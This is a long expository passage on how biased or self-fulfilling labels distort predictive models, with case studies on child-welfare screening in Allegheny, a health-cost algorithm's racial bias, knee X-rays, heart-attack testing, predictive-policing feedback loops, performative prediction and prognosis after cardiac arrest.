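Other objections concern the features the Allegheny tool uses. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research organisation, examined the tool with the American Civil Liberties Union. HRDAG (2023) reports a concern that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities, since nothing a parent does now can change an old record. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, adds that the tool's data include behavioural health records, which often reveal a disability, and that families cannot amend past data.

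The target could make this worse, much as uneven policing distorts rearrest labels. If caseworkers and courts remove children from disabled parents more readily than from other parents whose children are in equal danger, the model will raise disabled parents' scores. Adding the decisions of screeners who share that prejudice would not correct the scores.

One such family has sued the county. *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) reports that Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who have intellectual disabilities, took their seven-month-old daughter to a doctor in 2021 because she was refusing her bottle. Within weeks, the county had placed her in foster care. According to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, the couple were told, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." Their lawyer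 also filed a discrimination complaint with the US Justice Department.

The Hackneys' lawsuit names the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors as defendants, according to WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter*. NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool, reports that a federal judge has refused to dismiss the suit. The group doubts that the Justice Department is still investigating. The county says the tool supports professional judgment without replacing it, and cites an ethical review that found the tool appropriate, mainly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. In October 2026, the county still described the tool as in use on its website.

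## Health costs and knee X-rays: labels that measure the wrong thing

In the bail and hotline studies, many outcomes were missing because a judge had jailed the defendant or a screener had turned away the call. Health cost data don't have this gap, because insurers record what they spend on every patient they cover. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, showed that a model can predict costs accurately and still direct help to the wrong people.

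### Choosing patients for extra care

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores that a widely used commercial algorithm gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

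The researchers compared these scores with the number of chronic conditions each patient had in the year the algorithm was predicting. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The estimate uses patients' actual health in the coming year, which no model could know in advance, so a better label alone would not produce the whole increase.

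### Why accurate predictions of cost were biased

The algorithm treated the two groups almost equally if we judge it by the label it learned. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. If R is the score, C the cost and H the number of chronic conditions, then

E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

Both statements can be true because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, but some may have lacked transport or been unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite research on Black patients' distrust of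 the health system and on how doctors perceive them differently.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for people who can easily see a doctor, and $2,000 for people who can't. Someone with two conditions and good access will cost $6,000, and so will someone with three conditions and poor access. An accurate model of cost gives them the same score.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label, because it reliably measures how much health care people use. The mistake was to treat use as a measure of need when some people have much less access to care than others.

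### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of test patients each model scored highest. The middle columns give these patients' share of all test patients' costs or conditions.

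| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, but all three find patients who are both sick and expensive. The Black share of the group, however, nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. A developer who looked only at the middle columns might miss this and think the choice of label is a minor technical matter.

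The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of patients' needs too. Doctors can record a condition only if the patient comes to see them, so the count probably understates illness among people with poor access to care. The programme's real aim is to help the patients who would benefit most, and developers assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs.

The hospital did not enrol patients on the algorithm's advice alone, so doctors could correct the scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have raised the figure to 26.9%. The simulations leave out practical matters such as eligibility, but they suggest that a model trained on the doctors' enrolment decisions would have kept most of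 the bias.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer kept the same features and training process but changed the label to an index that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

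Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, used synthetic data from the original study to find the patients whose health the cost label measures badly. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of conditions and grouped patients with similar medical histories. The average prediction was almost exactly right, at 1.35 conditions against an actual 1.36. But predictions were 0.78 conditions too low for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the data, and too high for healthier patients. The group with low predictions included about half of the Black patients' records and a third of the White patients' records, and its predictions were further off for Black patients.

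Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in their label. The model trained on cost made errors in the same places as the commercial score, while the model trained on conditions had no detectable error in any group. Part of that advantage comes from the test itself, because it counted conditions, which the second model was trained to predict.

### Knee pain that the experts' grades did not explain

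In a 2021 study of knee pain, which shared two researchers with the health-cost study, the experts' grade was the poorer label. Radiologists judge osteoarthritis, a wearing of the joint, by giving an X-ray a Kellgren–Lawrence grade from 0 to 4. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients with the same grade. Earlier research had therefore pointed to causes outside the knee, such as stress. But that conclusion depends on the grade being complete, because knee damage that it leaves out would produce the same pattern.

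The researchers tested this by training a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. The 4,172 patients had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They answered questions about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, and their answers gave each knee a score from 0 for the most pain to 100 for the least. The researchers trained the network on 25,049 images and tested it on 11,320 images from 1,295 other patients.

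They did not discard the radiologists' work entirely. During training, the network tried to minimise

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ·Σ (C_j − Ĉ_j)²

where Y is the pain score, the C_j are 19 features that radiologists had recorded, including the grade, and λ sets how much those features count. A hat marks the network's prediction. The second term encouraged the network to notice what radiologists notice, but the researchers chose the final version by how well it predicted pain. Once trained, it needed only the X-ray.

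The network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain (an R² of 0.16), compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade. The researchers then measured how much of the racial gap each could account for, using a regression of the form

pain = a + b × (patient is Black) + c × severity

Here b is the gap that remains between Black and other patients whose knees look equally damaged.

| Measure of severity held constant | Remaining gap in points | Share of the gap accounted for |
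|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's score | 6.1 | 43% |

Doctors developed the grade decades ago in white British populations, so it may miss kinds of damage that are more common or more painful in other people. The researchers found some support for this when they retrained the network without any Black patients. It then accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large sets that included Black patients averaged 4.9 times. When the researchers sorted the network's scores into five levels of the same sizes as the grades, its R² was still 0.15, so the grade's coarseness was not the main problem.

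### Pain scores as judgments

A pain score is also a person's judgment. Two people with the same damage may give different answers because one is under stress or because they have different ideas of what counts as severe pain, and no instrument can check either answer. The patient is an unusual kind of expert, though, who knows the pain directly but usually has no training in reading X-rays.

The network can use these scores because its only input is the image. It learns the average pain of people whose knees look alike, so the effects of causes outside the knee, such as a bad week at work, largely cancel out, much as Goldberg's regressions averaged out his psychologists' inconsistency. They don't cancel out if the cause correlates with something visible in the image. An X-ray may reveal a patient's weight, for example, and a network might even detect race from it and predict more pain for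 Black patients on that basis alone.

The researchers therefore checked whether the network predicted pain better than the grade within each racial, income and education group, and among people of similar weight. It did, so it had learned more than how to recognize a patient's group, although that recognition could still account for some of the 43%. Among patients with equal pain at the start, a network score worse by one standard deviation was also associated with 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

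Even so, 84% of the variation in pain remained unexplained, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network was using. In a simulation, replacing the grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. But the researchers did not observe how surgeons made decisions, and did not test whether using the score would change treatment or help patients.

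Later research relies heavily on the same data. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* reviews 33 studies of models that predict how the disease will develop. Of these studies, 97% trained models on the dataset from the pain study, and only 27% tested a model on data from elsewhere. Models that predicted surgery had the highest typical AUC, 0.87, compared with 0.78 for joint damage and 0.79 for symptoms. But whether someone has surgery depends partly on access to care, so a developer who chose the most predictable label would repeat the mistake of the cost algorithm.

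### Testing for heart attacks

Outcomes can also reveal errors that a model trained on experts' judgments would copy. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 visits to one hospital's emergency department. Doctors who suspect a blocked heart artery can order a stress test or a catheterisation, in which a cardiologist injects dye into the arteries to look for a blockage. The hospital's doctors ordered one of these tests after 2.9% of visits. About 15% of the tested patients then had a stent or bypass surgery to treat a blockage.

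Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment. This label is partly a cardiologist's decision, but the cardiologist had a much clearer view of the arteries than the emergency doctor did.

Over-testing was fairly easy to find because the result of every test was on record. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests were followed by treatment, compared with 55% in the tenth with the highest. Testing looked worthwhile on average, at $89,714 per year of life saved, but 62% of tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved.

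Under-testing was harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group, but they might have had good reasons for not testing the rest. They had information the model lacked, from seeing the patient and from the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk untested patients would find about ten times as many blockages as the doctors had found, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered implausible. When they added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients, so the doctors' extra information was clearly valuable.

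The researchers therefore used the model only to pick out groups of patients, not to fill in the missing test results. They then counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and diagnosed heart damage among the untested patients over the next 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients, but 15.6% among the small group with the highest predicted risk. Apart from deaths, the data included only events that brought the patient back to the same health system, so the true rates may be higher.

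Doctors may have recognised the danger but thought some of these patients too frail for treatment, so Mullainathan and Obermeyer had excluded people with signs of frailty in their records. They then looked at untested patients who had not even had an ECG, a cheap test that doctors give to anyone they suspect of a heart problem. In the highest-risk quarter, 4.3% of these patients still had a serious event. The researchers also compared shifts on which doctors happened to test more or fewer patients, as in the leniency designs used in bail research. High-risk patients who arrived on the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die within a year, but more testing had no detectable effect on patients overall.

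A model trained to copy the doctors would have learned both kinds of error. The version of the risk model that best matched their testing decisions used 49 variables, while the version that best predicted test results used 224. The doctors also gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

### Diagnoses that an ECG cannot show

The doctors' extra information causes problems when a developer trains a model only on tested patients. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from an ECG whether a catheterised patient would need a stent or bypass. The models worked well on other catheterised patients, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among untested patients, their AUCs for predicting serious heart events within 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

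An invented example shows how a ranking can reverse. Unstable angina is a sudden shortage of blood to the heart that does not kill a detectable amount of muscle, and it can occur with a normal ECG. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with abnormal ECGs have it, and so do 10 of 100 with normal ECGs.

- Doctors test 80 of the patients with abnormal ECGs because of the ECG alone, and find 8 cases, or 10%. Of the 20 they don't test, 2 have the condition, also 10%.
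- They test only 12 of the patients with normal ECGs, those with alarming symptoms, and find 8 cases, or 67%. Of the 88 they don't test, 2 have the condition, or about 2%.

A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients will learn that a normal ECG is a sign of danger, even though it is a sign of safety among untested patients.

Schubert and colleagues compared labels directly, using ECGs from patients in Chongqing who had all had their arteries examined. They trained one model for each diagnosis and then applied the models to untested patients at an American emergency department.

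| Training label | AUC for serious heart events in untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack with a completely or almost completely blocked artery | 0.71 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.69 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.68 |
| Unstable angina | 0.31 |
| STEMI, NSTEMI or unstable angina | 0.52 |

The broad label in the last row is clinically the most complete, but the model trained on it was almost useless because it mixed real signs of disease with the misleading pattern from unstable angina. Serious heart events are an imperfect standard, since some have nothing to do with a missed diagnosis. But a developer who tested the models only on patients with known diagnoses would not have seen the reversal.

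### Comparing candidate labels

A developer can look for problems like these before settling on a label:

1. List several labels that could reasonably stand for the construct, and train a model on each with the same features and method.
2. Use every model to score the same new cases, including the kinds of people whose outcomes are usually missing.
3. Compare whom each model would select at the cutoff the organisation will actually use.
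4. Examine the cases on which the models disagree, both by group and one at a time.
5. Judge those cases by a measure that none of the models learned from.

Suppose a programme has 30 places for 1,000 patients, and the models trained on cost and on health select 18 of the same patients. Each model then selects 12 patients whom the other leaves out. Doctors couldn't carefully review all 1,000 files, but they can review these 24, and their judgments about these patients can affect which label is chosen.

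*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* suggests that developers may not need much data to compare labels. It tested a method called AEquity on the three labels from the health-cost study and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, with equal numbers of Black and White people, was enough to identify the least biased label.

The measure of need used in the last step requires the most care. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals use it, sets three conditions for this measure. It must not be calculated from the training label or the data behind that label, it must come from outside the model's data, and a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need. If the verdict on a model depends on which measure is used, the framework calls for developers to obtain an independent one. Obermeyer and colleagues had something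 close to an independent measure in their blood-pressure readings and laboratory results, because the commercial algorithm used only insurance claims.

Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the labels may share a flaw. Total costs, avoidable costs and recorded diagnoses all miss illness in people who never reach a clinic. To find these people, a health system would have to collect new data, for example by offering free check-ups to a random sample of its members.

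## Policing and medical prognosis: predictions that change the outcomes

Police records, like medical records, miss much of what they are meant to measure. Predictive policing adds a further problem when a model trained on police records determines where officers patrol, because the patrols influence which crimes officers record next, and so what the next version of the model learns.

### Drug crime in Oakland

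In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested a predictive policing algorithm on Oakland's records of drug crime. The algorithm was published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of such software. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the algorithm's predicted risk of another in the same area. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes.

The researchers also needed a measure of drug use that did not come from the police. They combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's residents, and estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. The estimated rates of drug use were fairly even across the city. But in the 2010 police data, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

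Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would send extra police to each square. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. This first result reflected only a construct gap, since the algorithm was reproducing the pattern of where police had found drugs before. In a second experiment, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would happen in the areas it was already targeting.

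PredPol replied that it does not predict drug crimes because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Another objection is that people don't always use drugs where they live. HRDAG answers in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. The second experiment doesn't depend on the survey, since extra recorded crime in targeted areas would distort even records that were representative at first. But the 20% increase in recorded crime is an assumption, so the experiment shows how a feedback loop could arise without showing how strong it is in practice.

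Human judgment may not avoid this problem, because police analysts often work from the same records. The Markup (2021) reports that PredPol's founders studied Los Angeles and found that police arrested people of colour at about the same rate whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol.

### An urn with two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple model of the loop. One officer covers two districts, and an urn holds a ball for every recorded crime, with a different colour for each district. Every day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

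Suppose North and South have equal amounts of crime and one recorded crime each, and that the officer finds a crime on every patrol. One possible run goes like this:

| Patrol | Chance of going north | District patrolled | Recorded crimes afterwards (North–South) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | North | 2–1 |
| 2 | 67% | North | 3–1 |
| 3 | 75% | South | 3–2 |
| 4 | 60% | North | 4–2 |
| 5 | 67% | North | 5–2 |
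| 6 | 71% | North | 6–2 |

North now appears in the records to have three times as much crime as South. This result isn't unusual, because every possible division of the six patrols, from 6–0 to 0–6, is equally likely from this starting point.

In the long run, the share of patrols going north settles at a random level drawn from a Beta(n, s) distribution, where n and s are the numbers of crimes on record in North and South at the start. If North begins with 60 records and South with 40, North's share will very probably settle between 50% and 70%. More patrols will not bring it to 50%, because the officer collects evidence only in the district he visits.

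If the crime rates differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to North and 11% of visits to South. Ensign and colleagues prove that South's share of patrols will tend towards 100%. When the two districts have equal numbers of records, South supplies 52.4% of the new ones. Once it has 52.4% of all records, it supplies 54.8% of the new ones, and so on. With rates this close, the process is extremely slow. If each district started with 100 records, South would typically need about 3 trillion more before its share reached 90%. A larger difference in crime, or a model that forgets old records, speeds up the process. In a simulation of two Oakland districts over 1,000 days, estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the first district, but the urn model ended up sending them all there.

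Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they enter the records even when no officer is nearby. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the first Oakland district gets about 60% of patrols under Ensign and colleagues' formula, much closer to the correct 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, but people who distrust the police probably report less.

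Their correction discards some of the crimes that officers discover. It keeps each record with a probability equal to the chance that the patrol would have gone to the other district. Suppose 90% of 1,000 patrols go north, and officers find a crime on 10% of visits to either district. On average, they find 90 crimes in the north and 10 in the south, and the correction keeps 9 from each.

- In North they find 90 crimes and keep 10% of them, which leaves 9.
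- In South they find 10 crimes and keep 90% of them, which also leaves 9.

This is similar to the propensity weighting in the hiring study, but it drops records instead of reweighting them. In the simulations, the corrected urn settled near the true crime rates. The same filtering also brought the PredPol algorithm's predictions close to the right level on average, though they remained noisy.

The police must know how likely a patrol was to visit each district, and every district needs some chance of a visit. They must also record whether officers discovered each crime or residents reported it, because the filter applies only to crimes that officers discovered. Finally, officers must discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If they search people more aggressively in North, the corrected records will still exaggerate North's crime. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution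 may fail if this last assumption is false.

Real crime patterns also shift, which can interrupt the loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used crime data from Baltimore and found that bias usually grew, but sometimes subsided and then intensified again when reported crime moved between neighbourhoods.

### Stable models and optimal models

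In the urn model, predictions change only the records of crime, but real predictions can also change the events themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted event less likely, as when extra patrols deter the crime that a model predicted. Similarly, a published forecast may influence an event, and a chatbot may influence the person who rates its answers.

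Ordinary supervised learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the data depend on the model. Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers, Z for a case with its features and outcome, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the loss, or penalty, that the model receives on that case. Write data(θ) for the cases and outcomes that occur once the model is in use. The performative risk is then

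PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from data(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. A performatively stable model, θ_S, has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

θ_S minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from data(θ_S)

If a developer retrains a stable model on the results of using it, the same model comes back.

An example adapted from the paper shows the difference. A bank lends to two equally large groups. Without the model's influence, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would default. The model predicts default rates of 50% + θ for the first group and 50% − θ for the second. These predictions affect interest rates, which in turn affect defaults, so the true default rates are 50% + (20% + 0.2θ) for the first group and 50% − (20% + 0.2θ) for the second.

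The bank first trains on old data and predicts a 70% default rate for the riskier group. The higher interest rates raise that group's defaults to 74%. The bank retrains and predicts 74%, and defaults rise to 74.8%. Further retraining leads to the stable model, where the prediction and the default rate both stay at 75%.

The optimal model predicts a default rate of 83.3% for the riskier group, but 76.7% then default. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188) because its predictions push people towards more extreme outcomes, which are easier to predict. "Optimal" here means that the model minimizes the chosen loss, squared error, which does not count how many people in the riskier group lose their homes.

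Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε limits how much the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. It was 0.2 in the bank example.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. A high value means that the loss has a clear lowest point.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.

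Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, the gap shrank by four-fifths each time, from 5 percentage points to 1 and then to 0.2. When people react too strongly, retraining may never reach a stable model. If a traffic app predicts a jam, drivers may avoid the road and leave it empty. The retrained app then predicts a clear road, drivers return, and the jam comes back.

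A stable model can still lead to a bad policy. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers default at the ordinary interest rate and 20% at a high rate, which the bank charges whenever predicted risk exceeds 15%. A model that predicts 20% and one that predicts 10% will both be right, because each leads the bank to charge the rate that makes its prediction correct. Both can be stable because the sudden change at 15% breaks the condition that would leave only one stable model. The borrowers are far better off with the model that predicts 10%, but a bank using the other will never see data showing that these borrowers default less often at the ordinary rate.

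Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have only weak effects and the loss is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that the two can be far apart in general and develop methods for reducing performative risk directly. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable. A developer who cares about the borrowers therefore has to include their welfare in the loss or measure it separately.

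### Why asthma looked safe

Human decisions can distort outcomes in the same way before anyone uses a model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) describes a project from the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

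Asthma patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The records therefore mostly showed how asthma patients fared with intensive treatment, whereas the decision to send someone home depends on how they would fare without it. A model trained to copy the doctors would not have rated these patients as low-risk, because the doctors admitted them in response to a danger that was not visible in their good outcomes.

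On one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still decided against using neural networks on patients. They could have corrected the asthma error, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received especially intensive care and looked safe for the same reason.

Caruana and colleagues later analysed 14,199 patients with a model that graphs the effect of each feature. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably because these patients received earlier or more intensive care. An expert can usefully add judgment to such a model by redrawing a graph or removing a feature. But the expert must first recognise that a pattern is misleading, and some misleading patterns will look medically plausible.

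### A harmful model whose accuracy improves

A model that guides treatment can make its own predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. To spare patients side effects, a hospital decides to treat only those predicted to live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would help.

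To see what happens to the model's accuracy, suppose the hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. It used to treat everyone, but now treats only patients with at least a 60% predicted chance of surviving six months.

| | Predicted survival | Survival when everyone had treatment | Survival under the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% | 70% |
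| Fast-growing tumours | 50% | 50% | 30% |

Twenty more people die within six months, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The two groups now differ more, which makes it easier to rank survivors above patients who die.

A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 50% survival for the second group and only 30% survived. The usual response is to retrain the model. The new model would predict 30%, the hospital would still withhold treatment, and 30% would survive. The model would now be well calibrated and performatively stable, so a calibration check would no longer warn the hospital.

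The opposite can also happen. Suppose no patients receive a heart drug at first, and 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have a heart attack. A model then identifies the high-risk group, doctors give them the drug, and heart attacks in that group fall to 12. The model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.53 because it has helped to prevent 18 of the heart attacks it predicted. A hospital that monitored only AUC might withdraw the model.

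Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that harmful self-fulfilling models can arise even in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. In their numerical experiments, such models appeared without extreme treatment effects. They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital adopts it, adopting it did not change outcomes, because either treatment stayed the same or it changed only for patients whose outcomes didn't depend on it. Their exact results don't cover hospitals where doctors already chose treatment case by case, as most do.

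A fixed cutoff can also hide medical progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies an artificial lung to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, such as some stem-cell transplant recipients with severe lung failure. If the technology improves enough to save these patients, the hospital's records will not show the improvement, because none of them receive an artificial lung.

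### Doctors who confirm their own prognoses

A developer who asks doctors for their prognoses instead of waiting for outcomes may not avoid these loops, because doctors also act on their own predictions. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect little or no recovery, and they and his family agree to withdraw life support. The decision may be reasonable, but once the doctors act on it, nobody can find out whether the prognosis was wrong.

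*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that learning suffers even when the doctors are right. Some patients would have recovered with continued treatment, and others would have died anyway. When doctors withdraw treatment, both groups die, and each death appears to confirm the prognosis.

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, collected the expert ratings that Shen and colleagues later used as labels. Thirty-eight specialists from several countries reviewed the cases of 1,431 patients who had died. In 64% of cases, at least one specialist thought the patient had had at least a 1% chance of waking and leaving hospital alive. All the reviewers agreed on this in 16% of cases and disagreed in the other 48%. The estimated chances were usually small, and in 69% of cases every reviewer put them at 5% or less.

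These ratings are better labels than the recorded deaths, because the reviewers could consider what would have happened with continued treatment. The reviewers also did well on 30 hidden test cases of patients who had recovered, never putting the chance of recovery below the 25–50% band. The researchers had no similar test for patients whose treatment had stopped. The reviewers knew these patients had died, and they had gained their experience in hospitals where such deaths seem to confirm doctors' expectations. Reviewers from the hospital that had treated the patients were also more pessimistic than outsiders. Averaging all the reviewers' ratings would not remove any pessimism they share.

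Better evidence comes from places where treatment continues. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest. None had treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Single warning signs were unreliable in the first week. Of the patients who later recovered and had been tested, 17% had lacked normal eye reflexes. But by the end of the second week, none of the patients with two or more warning signs recovered well.

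Goetze and colleagues also examined 39 patients they had excluded because of early withdrawal of care. Their results on every test were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly despite continued care, so most of the withdrawals probably did not prevent a recovery. Larger studies in South Korea and Italy had also found no false alarms when two recommended tests agreed. Still, only 33 patients in the German study recovered, too few to rule out an error rate of several percent. The strict rule also identified less than a quarter of the patients who did badly.

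### Breaking the loop

Developers can remove some self-confirming outcomes by choosing which cases to train on. *Predicting neurological recovery with Canonical Autocorrelation Embeddings* trained its model only on coma patients who survived, so that the model wouldn't copy mistaken decisions to withdraw life support. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a milder approach, giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Both methods reduce the influence of misleading deaths, but they bring back the problem of selective labels, because the patients they exclude or give less weight are mostly those whom doctors considered hopeless.

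Hospitals can also separate the prognosis from the decision to withdraw treatment. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* describes a trial in which doctors must generally wait for a formal assessment, at least 72 hours after a patient joins, before withdrawing treatment because they expect a poor outcome. An outside physician who doesn't know which trial treatment the patient received makes the assessment and gives no advice about withdrawal. Waiting gives more patients time to wake up, although their families and doctors still act on the assessment.

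Randomization provides the clearest evidence. A police force could send some patrols to randomly chosen districts and use what those officers find to estimate crime without the influence of earlier predictions. In medicine, as Caruana and colleagues note, it is usually unethical to randomize patients' care just to collect better training data. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomizing access to the model instead, so that some doctors see its predictions and others don't, and comparing how the two groups' patients fare. This shows whether using the model helps, which no measure of accuracy can show. The trial of risk scores in child protection took a similar approach.

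A developer can also build treatment into the model and predict two outcomes for every patient:

benefit of treatment = P(Y₁ = 1 | X) − P(Y₀ = 1 | X)

With Y = 1 for survival, the benefit in the radiotherapy example is 70% − 70% = 0 for slow-growing tumours and 50% − 30% = 20 percentage points for fast-growing ones. If the hospital chose patients by this benefit, it would treat the right ones. But it had always treated everyone, so it can't learn the survival rates without treatment, 70% and 30%, from its own records. It would need data from a randomized trial, or from hospitals that treated some similar patients and not others. Data from such hospitals work only if the records include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

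Once a model is in use, a hospital needs to monitor who receives treatment and how patients fare, as well as the model's accuracy. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, guidance from American and European medical regulators concentrates on predictive performance. For the radiotherapy model, separate figures for each type of tumour would show survival falling from 50% to 30% after the policy changed. A comparison over time can mislead if the hospital changed something else at the same time, so it helps to compare the results with those of similar hospitals that have not adopted the model.

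## Forecasts and research proposals: language models trained on what later happened

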